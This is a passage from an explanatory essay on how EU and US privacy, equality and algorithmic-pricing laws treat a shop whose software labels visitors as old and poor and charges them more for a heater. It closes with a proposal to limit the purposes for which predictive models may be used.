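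Some national laws go further. Germany bans age discrimination in everyday mass transactions unless the seller has an objective reason. France bans discrimination against people made vulnerable by their economic situation, if that situation is apparent or known to the person discriminating. A shop whose software had guessed that a customer was poor might argue that it did not know this.

EU law can also protect people who don't belong to the group, under what is called discrimination by association. In a 2008 case, the Court of Justice held that a mother could rely on the ban on disability discrimination when her employer treated her worse because of her disabled son. A 2015 case is closer to segment targeting. A Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high to read easily, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court held that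 a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

The electricity company could disadvantage people without finding out their ethnicity. If our shop had used a label such as "Roma, low income", the ruling would also support claims by people its software had mislabelled. The obstacle for the 900 people wrongly labelled as old and poor is that EU law doesn't prohibit shops from discriminating on those grounds.

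### De-identified data in American privacy laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about 20 states have their own. California's law does not cover "aggregate consumer information", meaning information about a group or category of consumers that nobody can reasonably link to a person, household or device. The shop's label fits that description well.

California also excludes de-identified data, but only if the business publicly commits not to re-identify anyone and binds recipients to the same rules by contract. HIPAA's Safe Harbor requires neither condition. Virginia and most of the other states have similar exemptions and conditions.

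The label loses its exemption once the shop links it to a browser. California's definition of personal information includes cookie codes and the inferences a business draws to profile someone. In 2022, the state's attorney general confirmed that people have a right to see such inferences, even those the business made itself. A customer in California could therefore ask to see the label "over 65, low income" and tell the shop not to sell it. As in Europe, she couldn't use the privacy law to demand the $50 price.

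### Laws on algorithmic pricing

Since November 2025, New York law has required most sellers that set a price with an algorithm using a customer's personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" in capital letters. Sellers can be fined up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation challenged the law on free-speech grounds, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

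The law defines personal data as data that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. The shop could argue that the model set the $58 price from the label alone and never received any personal data. New York could reply that the software that chose which price to show is part of the algorithm, and that it used data from the visitor's browser. New York's argument seems stronger, because otherwise any seller could avoid the notice by splitting its system in two.

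A customer who sees the notice can still either pay $58 or shop elsewhere. That choice helps people who compare prices, but the shop chose this segment because its members rarely compare them.

Other state pricing laws don't depend on personal data, but they target coordination between competitors. California restricted competitors' use of shared pricing algorithms from January 2026, and New York has banned software that coordinates rents between landlords. Neither law would apply to one shop acting alone.

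### American civil-rights law

No US federal civil-rights law prevents an ordinary shop from charging customers more because they are old or poor. An 1866 law bans racial discrimination in contracts, including sales, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, religion and national origin in places such as hotels and restaurants. Neither law covers age or income.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would apply, however, if the shop let customers pay for the heater in instalments with interest. It bans lenders from discriminating against people because of their age or because their income comes from public assistance. A statistical scoring system may consider age, but it can't count it against an applicant aged 62 or over.

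State laws can also be broader. In 2018, a California appeals court allowed a class action against the dating app Tinder, which charged people aged 30 or over $19.99 a month for a premium service that cost younger people $9.99 or $14.99. Tinder argued that younger people had less money. The court refused to accept age as a general stand-in for income, because many people over 30 have less money than some younger people.

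This decision would help older Californians who saw the $58 price. But California's Supreme Court held in 1991 that the same civil-rights law doesn't prohibit discrimination based on income, so the shop would have a better defence if its label were only "low income".

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A shop could avoid using an explicit label by raising the price for everyone with an old device. In American law, deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic is disparate treatment. A neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others may instead have a disparate impact, which can be illegal even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma for jobs that didn't need one.

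Federal law allows disparate-impact claims over jobs and housing but not over most retail prices, and the Civil Rights Act of 1866 requires proof of intent to discriminate. In 2015, ProPublica found that the Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online course depending on the customer's ZIP code. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price. The company said it had set its prices by region.

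Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules even where they apply. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, closed its remaining cases based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The consumer finance regulator moved to remove disparate impact from its credit rules in November 2025, and the housing department did the same for its housing rules in January 2026.

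An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing. Workers, tenants and state governments can still sue. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that also cover automated decisions.

Private lawsuits are a weak substitute for federal enforcement. Someone who sees one job ad or one loan offer usually can't tell what others saw. The Justice Department's 2022 settlement required Meta to measure its delivery of housing ads, and few individual plaintiffs could obtain anything similar. The federal retreat makes little difference in the heater example, because the price was already legal under federal law.

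### Identifiability or treatment

Defenders of rules based on identifiability can point out that the rules apply before anyone is harmed. A visitor to a shop can ask what it has recorded about her without first proving that it treated her unfairly. The rules also cover any attribute, including income and the unusual combinations that software finds, such as Welsh dog owners who exercise, and they leave researchers free to use anonymous data. In the SRB case, the Court added the practical reason that a company can't inform people or answer their requests if it can't identify them.

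The weakness of these rules is that a company can comply by reducing what it knows about individuals while still acting on what it knows about groups. The shop could delete every customer's name and the price gap would still be $8. Treating "singling out" as identification deals with much of this problem online, because websites need some way to tell visitors apart, but it doesn't help with prices that vary by neighbourhood or time of day.

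Rules about how people are treated apply directly to the price, so they would still work if the shop used no personal data, and they can cover people it had labelled by mistake. But they protect only the characteristics that lawmakers have listed. They also need exceptions, since a strict ban on age-based prices would abolish discounts for pensioners as well as surcharges. Courts would have to separate the two by asking why the shop charged different prices and who benefited.

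People can also discover and challenge unequal treatment more easily if they can see their label and know that an algorithm set the price. Privacy laws can give them this evidence, which they can then use to seek a remedy under equality laws. In the United States and much of Europe, customers may have a right to learn that the shop labelled them as poor, but the shop benefits because they usually have no right to the price that richer people pay.

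### Limiting the purpose of predictive models

Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier have worked out his limits on purpose in more detail. Their rule would apply earlier than either approach, when a company builds or reuses a predictive model. They start from the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, which generally bars a company from collecting personal data for one purpose and using it for an incompatible one. A company can escape that limit by anonymising the data and training a model on it. The finished model may contain no personal data, so the company can sell it or use it for something the people in the data never agreed to.

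Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the example of a model trained on psychiatric patients' data to help with diagnosis. An employer that obtained the model could use it to screen job applicants who had never been patients. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would prevent this by limiting the model, as well as the data, to a set purpose, and by applying that limit to anyone who later acquired the model.

Suppose the shop trained its sorting software to recognise older visitors so it could show them larger text. Under the proposal, using the same software to raise their prices would break the law, even if the training data were anonymous and no equality law protected age. A regulator could act before customers noticed the price difference.

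EU law makes an exception to purpose limitation for research and statistics. In a draft for the Digital Omnibus, the Council of the EU (2026) restated that these uses should count as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. The GDPR's introduction says that statistical results should not support decisions about a particular person. This seems to rule out applying them to an individual visitor, but it gives little protection once someone has turned the results into a model that is no longer personal data.

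The proposal would be hard to enforce if companies could choose purposes as vague as "improving customer experience". It would also be hard to apply to general-purpose language models, because their developers train them for almost any task. The heater shop needed only an existing model, a four-word label and a question to set its price, so a limit on purpose would have to cover what the shop does with the model as well as what the developer built it for.
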